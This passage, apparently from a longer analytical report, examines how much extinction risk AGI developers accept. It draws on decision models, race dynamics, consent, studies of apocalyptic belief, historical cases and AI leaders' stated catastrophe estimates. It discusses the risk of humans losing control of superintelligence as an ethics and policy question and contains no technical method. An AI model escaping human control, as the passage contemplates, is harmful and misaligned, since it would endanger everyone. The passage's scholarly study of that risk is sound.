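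Bostrom's paper advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before putting it into general use. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system itself to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a stricter condition for such a delay. In its model, postponing safety work is worthwhile only if stronger AI models make that work more productive and earlier knowledge would have gone out of date. A late pause also requires the leading company to stop when it is closest to its goal, while rivals may be only months behind.

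Most of Bostrom's results depend on counting only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss and a delay is a relatively small one, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper's web version also opens with advice not to fixate on the numbers. The paper is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a 97% risk is acceptable, all things considered.

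Averaging over people also creates a problem. Bostrom notes that *p* could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under the simple model, launching is then the better choice even if it is certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, as long as the other three live for 1,400 years each, because those three would live more years in total than all 100 would have without the launch. Most people would call that mass murder, so a larger total of life-years can't by itself justify the gamble.

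Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. He therefore knows the argument, but the summary doesn't show that he accepts it or that it has influenced Anthropic.

### Where end-of-the-world belief could enter

None of this reasoning requires religious belief. Jones uses standard economics, and Bostrom explicitly leaves theology out. An atheist whose mother has Alzheimer's disease could have a high *G*, and someone who expects no paradise at all could still accept some risk. Scott Aaronson, who doubted that the singularity was near, gives 2% as his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction at which he would let AI development continue. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save people from other dangers that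 threaten humanity. Häggström adds that a limit like this has to cover AI development as a whole. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Eschatology could still distort the numbers that people put into the formulas, most obviously by inflating *G*. A person who pictures the end of all suffering may use a *G* of 100 and so accept a 99% risk, while a doctor who expects better medicines would use 1.1 and accept 9%. But inflating *G* matters only when the alternative is never building AGI.

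Certainty that superintelligence is near makes delay seem more harmful. If it could cure ageing in five years, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people it would have saved, but if it is two centuries away, a year's delay would harm nobody now alive. Someone who is sure of an early date will therefore tend to overestimate *d*, especially if they are old enough to fear missing it.

Developers who believe AGI is inevitable compare building it with letting someone else build it, rather than with a world without AGI. Suppose that *G* is 1.1 and a company's own AI would carry a 20% risk. Building is worth 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, which is worse than the value of 1 for never building. But if a rival would otherwise build one with a 30% risk, holding back is worth only 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, so the company does better by going ahead. This holds whenever the chance that the rival will build anyway exceeds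 about 52%. Even a modest expected benefit can therefore justify a risk that would be unacceptable if everyone could be stopped from building.

The conviction that one's own group must build AGI matters here because the company is judging both its own risk and its rival's. People who see themselves as chosen for a task are likely to judge their own side too favorably, but so are people who simply work for the company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that those who worry most about extinction and about a rival's weaker safeguards have the most reason to race, even if their own safety research is inadequate. If the race then raises the company's own risk from 20% to 30%, the company has gained nothing by entering.

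The claim that an AI race is inevitable can also be disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can lead countries to accept a moratorium when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. Critics of a ban reply that China would continue anyway, citing Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. That plan is evidence of a race today, but it does not show what China would do under an enforceable treaty.

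Successionism changes the calculation by raising the value of the bad outcome. If human extinction would leave behind machines worth *E*, the threshold becomes (*G* − 1)/(*G* − *E*). With *G* at 1.1, a person who thinks the machines would be half as valuable as present life should accept a risk of up to 17%, instead of 9%. If they would be just as valuable, no risk is too high. Fear of an outcome worse than extinction, such as endless torture, makes *E* negative and lowers the threshold.

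The risk an individual is willing to accept may also be too high for humanity as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A mortal person has only a few decades to lose, while humanity may have a very long future. An executive who hopes to live forever could therefore be taking a risk that is reasonable for himself but not for everyone else.

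### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should live as believers, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Similarly, as the prize *G* in the now-or-never formula grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, and any chance of success justifies building. Jones gets this result for infinite wealth when γ is 1 or less, and he finds it "unappealing".

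A gamble on AGI is not always Pascalian, because a developer who puts the chance of success at 80% isn't relying on a tiny probability, however large the prize. The developer also stakes other people's lives, whereas Pascal's believer gives up some of his own pleasures.

Letting tiny chances of vast gains or losses decide also leads to absurd results. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if the 10 quadrillion people who might live on earth in future are also counted. Some estimates of how many people might live in space are so large that even a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. On that reasoning, it would be wrong to cross the street, because an accident might set off a global catastrophe. Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths very seriously but does not treat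 the calculation as decisive.

An infinite prize doesn't help decide when to build AGI either. If building now and building in ten years each have some chance of leading to eternal life, both have infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank them even if waiting is much safer. Choosing between them requires comparing their chances of success, as the formula for waiting does.

The prize is not infinite if there is a limit to how good life can get. Jones's models set such a limit on the value of wealth when γ is above 1, but not on the value of extra years. Bostrom's paper lets extra years count for less as lives get longer, but the effect is mild and lengthens the best waiting times only somewhat. A person who thinks the thousandth year of life would matter much less than the fiftieth should accept far less risk than Bostrom's headline figure.

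### The objection from consent

Even a correct calculation may not entitle anyone to act on it without the consent of the people at risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Bostrom's surgery comparison also runs into the problem of consent, since a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be committing a crime even if the operation was likely to prolong the patient's life.

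One reply is that nobody consented to the present situation either, in which about 170,000 people die every day. A ban on superintelligence would also be imposed on people who would rather take the chance. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Jones's model similarly implies that poor people should be readier than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. By that reasoning, the executives of AI companies, who are very rich, should be unusually cautious about risking their lives for more wealth. No single threshold of acceptable risk suits everyone, so the case for asking people is stronger than the case for letting a few executives apply their own.

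If everyone had to consent, one refusal could stop any project that affects the whole world. Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense does not fit such cases, and argues instead for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent at all, and guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. A calculation of life expectancy can't show that this guess is wrong, because people may care more about their grandchildren or the survival of humanity than about living for centuries.

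In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the institute's polling, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper adds that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. The institute's question did not offer respondents a longer life in return for accepting the risk, and Americans can't consent for the rest of the world. But the result gives AI leaders no basis for assuming that the public shares their threshold for acceptable risk.

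## Studies of end-time belief and risk among the public and in history

In theory, a promised paradise can justify a high acceptable-risk threshold, but that doesn't show that people who expect one accept more risk. Psychologists have tested a similar link in the American public, and there are historical cases of people who expected the end of the world or feared they might cause it. None of the studies sampled AI developers.

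### The End of World Beliefs Scale

The most thorough study is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then used it to survey 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. They pre-registered this main survey, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

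The questionnaire, called the End of World Beliefs Scale, has 25 items and measures five separate beliefs. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They answered questions about how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the paper's three extreme actions: spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

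| Dimension | What it measures | What high scorers tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | See the risk as more severe and support more extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | See the risk as more severe and support more extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Support less extreme action |
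| Personal control | How much influence the person feels they have over it | Tolerate more risk and support more extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | Tolerate more risk and support more extreme action |

In the American sample, 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime. Estimates like this depend heavily on the question. Religion in Public's *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020) reports that 35% of 3,100 American adults agreed in March 2020, as the pandemic was spreading, that the world was very likely entering the prophesied end times. In 2012, only 13% told the polling organisation PRRI that the end predicted in the Book of Revelation would come in their lifetime. People also mean different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, others the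 collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth.

The beliefs were related to people's answers about risk, but only moderately. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), they accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is respectable for a psychological questionnaire, but it says little about any one person. If a belief explains 16% of the variance in an answer, then knowing the belief shrinks the typical error in predicting that answer by

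1 − √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 8%.

StudyFinds also compares these figures with the less than 6% of variation explained by conservatism. But that is variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in attitudes to risk, so the comparison can't show whether those beliefs or conservatism better predict risk-taking.

### Why people who welcome the end might want drastic action

The result in the last row of the table matters most for AGI. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as critics of AI companies might expect, but they also wanted more extreme action against the risk. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* that the researchers found this puzzling. Someone who looks forward to the end would seem to have little reason to prevent it. The researchers checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking explained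 the result, and neither did.

Part of the explanation may be that the list of extreme actions includes martial law and revolution. These would end much of the present order, and a person who expects something better to follow might welcome them for that reason. If so, positive valence should predict support for overthrowing the government better than it predicts support for spending 10% of GDP. Some people also agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise their scores on valence, tolerance and extreme action together. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation, because it would also raise scores on divine causation, and higher scores there went with less support for extreme action.

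Billet suggested an explanation to DW only for the tolerance of risk. He thinks that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the end and that a utopia will follow. That describes hopeful AGI developers rather well. They expect the change soon, think that humans will cause it, feel able to influence it and think it will be good. If the survey's pattern held for them, they would see great danger in AI, tolerate it and favour drastic measures.

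There are good reasons not to assume that it holds. Non-religious participants scored very low on emotional valence, so most people in the sample who expected a good end probably expected God to bring it about, and few can have believed, as some AI developers do, that engineers would. AI was also only one example in the technological category, which included disinformation. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about that category.

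The survey asked people how much harm they would tolerate, whereas an acceptable-risk threshold concerns how much danger they would create through a project of their own. The study also can't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of risk each person read about, but not what that person believed about the end of the world. A third trait, such as a taste for upheaval, could produce both the beliefs and the attitudes.

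### Barker and Bearce on climate policy

An older study, Barker and Bearce's *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (2013), seems to show that end-time belief makes people passive. It used a 2007 survey that asked Americans whether they believed Jesus would return to Earth someday and whether global warming required immediate government action. In the sample, 56% believed in the Second Coming. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that this belief reduced the probability of strongly agreeing with government action by more than 12% and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10%. The analysis accounted for political ideology, demographics, belief in biblical authority and, indirectly, climate scepticism.

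Barker and Bearce explain this by believers' time horizons. In a passage quoted by Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, they write that believers "think a little bit like actuaries", except that believers estimate the life expectancy of the planet. If the Earth will end on a fixed date, there is less reason to make sacrifices now to protect people who would live after that date.

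The survey question is a poor measure of that idea. The writer Joe Carter, a hostile critic, points out in Religion & Liberty Online that the return of Jesus has been in the Nicene Creed since at least 381, so the question includes nearly every orthodox Christian. A person who believes that Jesus will return "someday" may expect him in ten thousand years. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, by a researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians, notes that the climate question also combines several claims, including that government should be the one to act. Many of those she met distrusted government for reasons other than end-time belief, or rejected the word "catastrophic" because they thought only the Bible foretells how the world will end.

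She did find some apathy that seemed to come from end-time belief, but only among people who were passionate about that belief. In a small-town Pentecostal church, one woman said spending on research was a waste because polar bears were "just a part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to". Most of the people she interviewed rejected that reasoning and pointed out that they still had bank accounts and sent their children to college. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate attitudes, likewise calls the evidence on end-time belief mixed.

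Billet's results suggest how the two studies fit together. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end was near wanted more done about global risks, the opposite of what a shortened time horizon should produce. People who thought God would cause the end wanted less done. The Second Coming is an end that God causes, so Barker and Bearce may have measured the effect of leaving the matter to God rather than that of expecting a short future. If so, their finding is a poor guide to engineers who expect humans to bring about the change.

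Hopes of personal survival might also matter. Levesque (2016), in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, describes five studies in which people who believed in literal immortality found the end of the world easier to accept than those who believed only in symbolic immortality, such as living on through their work or children. An engineer who hopes to upload his mind also expects literal immortality, but unlike a believer in the soul, he would need working computers and somebody to maintain them, which gives him a selfish reason to make sure that civilisation survives.

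### Sacred values and offers of money

A belief could also affect risk-taking by making people unwilling to consider trade-offs on a subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this with values that people call absolute, such as human life. In one experiment in Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues' *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. They thought better of him for hesitating if he had to choose between two dying boys, so they objected to weighing a life against money, not to hesitation itself.

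People are often less rigid about their sacred values than they claim. In his review *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) concluded that people often go along with trading away a sacred value when the trade is presented as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Some researchers inferred that sacred values are mostly for show, and that people will give them up for a high enough price.

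Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Moral absolutists", who rejected a compromise however much their people would gain from it, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The other participants also opposed compromise, but did not rule it out if their people would gain enough.

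Each participant then judged one version of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random:

- The plain deal required a painful concession. Israel, for example, would give up 99% of the West Bank.
- The sweetened deal added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years, or a thousand dollars a year for ten years for each Palestinian family.
- The symbolic deal added no money, but the other side also gave up something sacred. Palestinians, for example, would give up their claim to a right of return.

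Offering money made people who had not ruled out a compromise less opposed to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence against it. Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reaction. The odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three-quarters, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack fell by roughly half. Participants did not think the symbolic deals were more likely to bring peace, so a better perceived chance of success does not explain the softer reaction.

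Participants saw randomly assigned deals, so the money must have caused the extra anger. It is less clear why absolutists reacted differently from others, since they may have differed in many ways besides holding the value sacred. The deals were also hypothetical, and people may respond differently to a real offer.

Leaders may not be more calculating than their followers. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also interviewed leaders on both sides to compare their responses with the public's. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, who said that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". He may have been bargaining, but he asked for an apology rather than money.

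Something that isn't religious at the start, including a technology, can become a sacred value for some people. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that he and his colleagues found the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability. No published experiment appears to have shown that AGI is a sacred value for anyone. To show that it is, researchers would have to offer people at AI companies something valuable in return for giving up AGI, such as guaranteed funding for narrower systems that cure diseases, and see whether a larger offer made some of them angrier.

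Ordinary behaviour at the companies can't show whether people there are pursuing AGI or wealth, because both goals usually require the same choices. The young Yudkowsky comes closest to valuing AGI regardless of its expected results, since he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly depended on the probabilities. But he gave up that dedication when he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do, which suggests that he had valued AGI for its expected results.

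If AGI were sacred to some company leaders, paying them to slow down could make them resist more, while an equal sacrifice by a rival might make them resist less. This would be hard to recognise in practice, because a company that cares only about profit would also find it easier to pause if its competitors did.

### Failed dates and "When Prophecy Fails"

People often say that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said she received messages from beings on other planets. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and expected flying saucers to rescue the faithful. The psychologists sent observers who joined the group by pretending to believe.

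When no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now called newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this as a way of reducing "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. The believers had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy, so they could not easily admit that it was false, and each new convert would help reassure them that it was true.

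In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, an article in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*. Working from newly unsealed archives, he argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that most of it fell apart soon afterwards. He also found that the observers had interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped bring about the events the book treats as its climax. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it.

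It is harder to prove that the psychologists knew than that they interfered, because people can deceive themselves about their own data. Martin, under the name Sister Thedra, also spent most of her later life passing on messages from the same spiritual beings, so at least one believer kept much of her faith. But even if the psychologists reported honestly, a group this small, with several observers pretending to believe, would be poor evidence for a general law. An early attempt to repeat the finding also failed. In 1962 the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described more than a hundred members of a Christian sect who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members came out with their faith intact but did not start looking for converts.

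So if AGI fails to arrive on time, some AI leaders may double down and others may not. I. J. Good had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but in 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book on AI risk. Few AI forecasts have faced as clear a test as Martin's prediction of a flood, because AI progress is gradual and people disagree about what counts as AGI. A forecaster whose date passes can say that AGI has already arrived or is a little late.

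### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists who built the atomic bomb resemble AI developers more than a flying-saucer group does. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start fusion in the air's nitrogen. If each reaction released enough energy to set off the next, fusion would spread around the planet and kill everyone.

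Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project. Another physicist at the meeting, Hans Bethe, soon found that Teller's first estimate rested on unrealistic assumptions. The argument that settled the matter for most of them compares two rates. A hot region of air gains energy from fusion and loses it by radiation, and the fire can spread only if

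energy gained from fusion > energy lost to radiation.

In a report dated August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that air heated by a nuclear bomb would lose energy faster than fusion reactions could release it, at any temperature the air might reach and even on assumptions chosen to favour ignition. They still called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because the experimental data were poor. By then the United States had exploded several nuclear bombs, the first in July 1945. Scientists had done calculations before that first test, but the fullest written analysis of the danger was this report, a year later.

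The level of risk Compton would have accepted is less certain. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", and that without a firm conclusion that the air and sea were safe, "these bombs must never be made". This reads as a demand for near certainty. The famous number, about three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed him. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and the calculation put it slightly lower.

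Nobody seems to have found a document from the 1940s that sets such a limit, so it is safer to say that Compton later described a threshold than that the project had one. Bethe rejected the number in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probability. The calculation supports him, since it compares energies and does not produce odds. Compton may have given Buck, a novelist, the figure years later to convey how small a risk he had in mind, or she may have misunderstood him.

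The threshold of three in a million, even if it comes from a later account, is far stricter than most thresholds people now discuss for AI. For the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2% is more than 6,000 times as high. Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, before they build one.

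A calculation can't easily support a figure as low as three in a million, however, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. The total risk is at least

(chance that the argument is flawed) × (chance of disaster if it is flawed).

If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of disaster, the risk is already ten in a million. Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. AI developers are in a worse position because they have no physical law that limits what a superintelligence could do.

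The Manhattan Project shows that people can take a risk they have seriously discussed as the end of the world without hoping for a paradise afterwards. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first was enough to start the project. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no working bomb programme, was a rare exception. Momentum, curiosity and new reasons such as the war with Japan can apparently keep a race going after its original reason has disappeared.

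The scientists joked about the danger too. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled being annoyed when Enrico Fermi offered to take bets before the Trinity test on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Fermi had studied the risk and probably thought it negligible, but anyone who heard only the joke could have wrongly concluded that he had been careless.

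### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the standard example of a technically skilled group that went from expecting the end of the world to killing people. Shoko Asahara founded it in the 1980s as a yoga school. He predicted a devastating war and at first taught that Aum could prevent or soften it by training enough enlightened followers. His recruits included graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine, some from leading universities.

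In 1989 members of Aum Shinrikyo killed a follower who wanted to leave, and later that year they murdered a lawyer who was helping members' families, together with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, and 24 other members stood for parliament and all lost. The group then tried and failed to make biological weapons, and turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

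In *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members of Aum, argues that Asahara moved from predicting the end of the world to trying to force it. Asahara also taught that killing could benefit the victims by saving them from bad karma, which let followers regard murder as kindness. But ordinary motives mattered too. The first killings protected the group from scandal, and the subway attack was largely an attempt to disrupt a police raid that the leaders knew was coming.

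Aum shows that scientific training doesn't protect people from this kind of belief, and that belief in a good end can help to excuse terrible means. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because people study Aum for its killings, while thousands of other groups that expected the end, such as the sect in the shelters, harmed nobody. The AI companies also lack most of what made Aum dangerous. Their staff can leave and join a competitor, and many have done so in protest over safety. The usual worry about AI developers is that they will cause a disaster they hoped to avoid, not that they intend to kill, as Aum's members did.

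### From the public to company leaders

A survey participant who tells Billet's team that he would accept martial law does not have to live under it, while an AI executive who accepts a risk exposes himself and everyone else to it. The executive also has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and these may affect his choice more than any belief does. Company founders were probably willing to take large risks before they thought about AGI, so hope and boldness could occur together among them even if neither caused the other.

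The survey's distinctions are more useful than its percentages for understanding these leaders. Asking an executive whether he thinks the world is about to change forever would reveal little about how he will act, because people who agree on that differ over who will cause the change, whether they can influence it and whether it will be good. Yudkowsky and an enthusiastic AI developer might both strongly believe that the change is near and that humans will cause it, but disagree sharply about whether it will be good.

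In the survey, people who thought that God controls the end supported less action to prevent global disasters, presumably because they saw little point in resisting. Some people in AI speak of superintelligence as inevitable, which also places the outcome beyond human control, though they don't attribute it to God. If the result carries over to AI leaders, a belief in inevitability could weaken their support for stopping AI even if they expect no paradise. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could add a few questions about technological inevitability to Billet's scale and give it to people who build AI.

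## What laboratory leaders did when safety and speed conflicted

Nobody has asked the leaders of AI companies Billet's questions, but they have made public decisions when safety and speed conflicted. If hope of a paradise makes people more willing to take risks, the strongest believers would continue where others stop. If belief in superintelligence mainly frightens people, the strongest believers would slow down first. If money and rivalry determine these decisions, leaders in similar positions would act alike whatever they believe.

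A leader might press on out of faith, rivalry or greed, so doing so is weak evidence of what they believe. An expensive decision to stop is stronger evidence, because greed and impatience wouldn't lead to it.

### Stated chances of catastrophe

Several company heads have said how likely they think a catastrophe is. Dario Amodei did so repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, while his company kept building AI. In July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not (Fortune, 2023). By June 2025 his range was 10–25% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). That September an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably terrible. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

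Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He thought humanity would be more likely to rally and prevent the disaster as the risk rose.

Some laboratory employees are at least as worried as their leaders. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

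These figures are much less precise than they look. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, saying that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing on the subject in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

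Estimating a risk is also different from saying how much risk is acceptable. Amodei's 25% is an estimate of the chance that AI leads to global disaster, and he believes that his company lowers it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers and governments behave. Someone who reasons this way can think the danger is enormous and still see his own work as reducing it. Amodei may be wrong about his work's effect, but he has not agreed to accept a 25% chance of disaster in exchange for a paradise.

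Musk has come closer to saying what critics fear. In July 2025, after his company xAI released Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This sounds like a high tolerance for risk that comes from curiosity rather than hope of salvation.

### Russell's one in 100 million

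In a pre-trial deposition on 2 December 2025, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compared the leaders' risk estimates with the risk he thinks people would accept. The deposition became public with other documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell says the risk should be no worse than the background risk from things like asteroids. He puts the level humanity would find reasonable at about 1 in 100 million a year, and says nothing he has heard from the chief executives suggests the true risk is anywhere near that low.

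Hubinger's estimate has a time limit, so it is the easiest to compare. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year,

about a million times Russell's limit. With eight billion people alive, Russell's limit amounts to 80 expected deaths a year and Hubinger's estimate to more than 80 million.

Russell's limit is his own judgement. People live with nuclear weapons, which probably carry a yearly risk of global catastrophe higher than 1 in 100 million, though hardly anyone has had a say in that. Even if Russell's limit should be a thousand times higher, Hubinger's figure would still exceed it by a factor of a thousand.

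AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. He had been giving similar warnings for years, so the fee probably didn't influence his opinion. But the jury never heard the comparison. The judge at the 2026 trial granted OpenAI's request to limit what Russell could discuss, which kept him from talking about threats to human existence, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*.

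In a court motion, OpenAI's lawyers had called Stuart Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Sam Altman and Russell both signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The motion is weak evidence of what Altman believes, because lawyers argue whatever helps their client. But it shows that OpenAI will dismiss a fear its chief executive has endorsed when that fear hurts its legal case.

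Russell blames competition for leaders' willingness to take risks they recognize. He testified that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had told him that the companies were in a race they could not pull out of. This is Russell's account of a private conversation, but it agrees with what other leaders say in public.

### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the executive most closely associated with the company's rapid growth. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had burned an effigy at a staff retreat, voted with the majority. His vote is some evidence against the idea that ritual and talk of a rapture made people reckless.

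Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed mostly because of Altman's character. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports his deposition of 1 October 2025, in which he acknowledged writing memos that accused Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He had sent the memos to the independent directors in disappearing emails, because he feared a leak, and had recommended that they dismiss Altman. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days after the dismissal, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The dismissal is therefore only indirect evidence about safety and speed, but it matters because Sutskever thought that the character of whoever controlled AGI would be decisive.

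The board then considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have removed one competitor from the race. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea. He gave no reason beyond not wanting the merger, but fear of a race was evidently not his overriding concern. Other directors were much more supportive, especially Helen Toner. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

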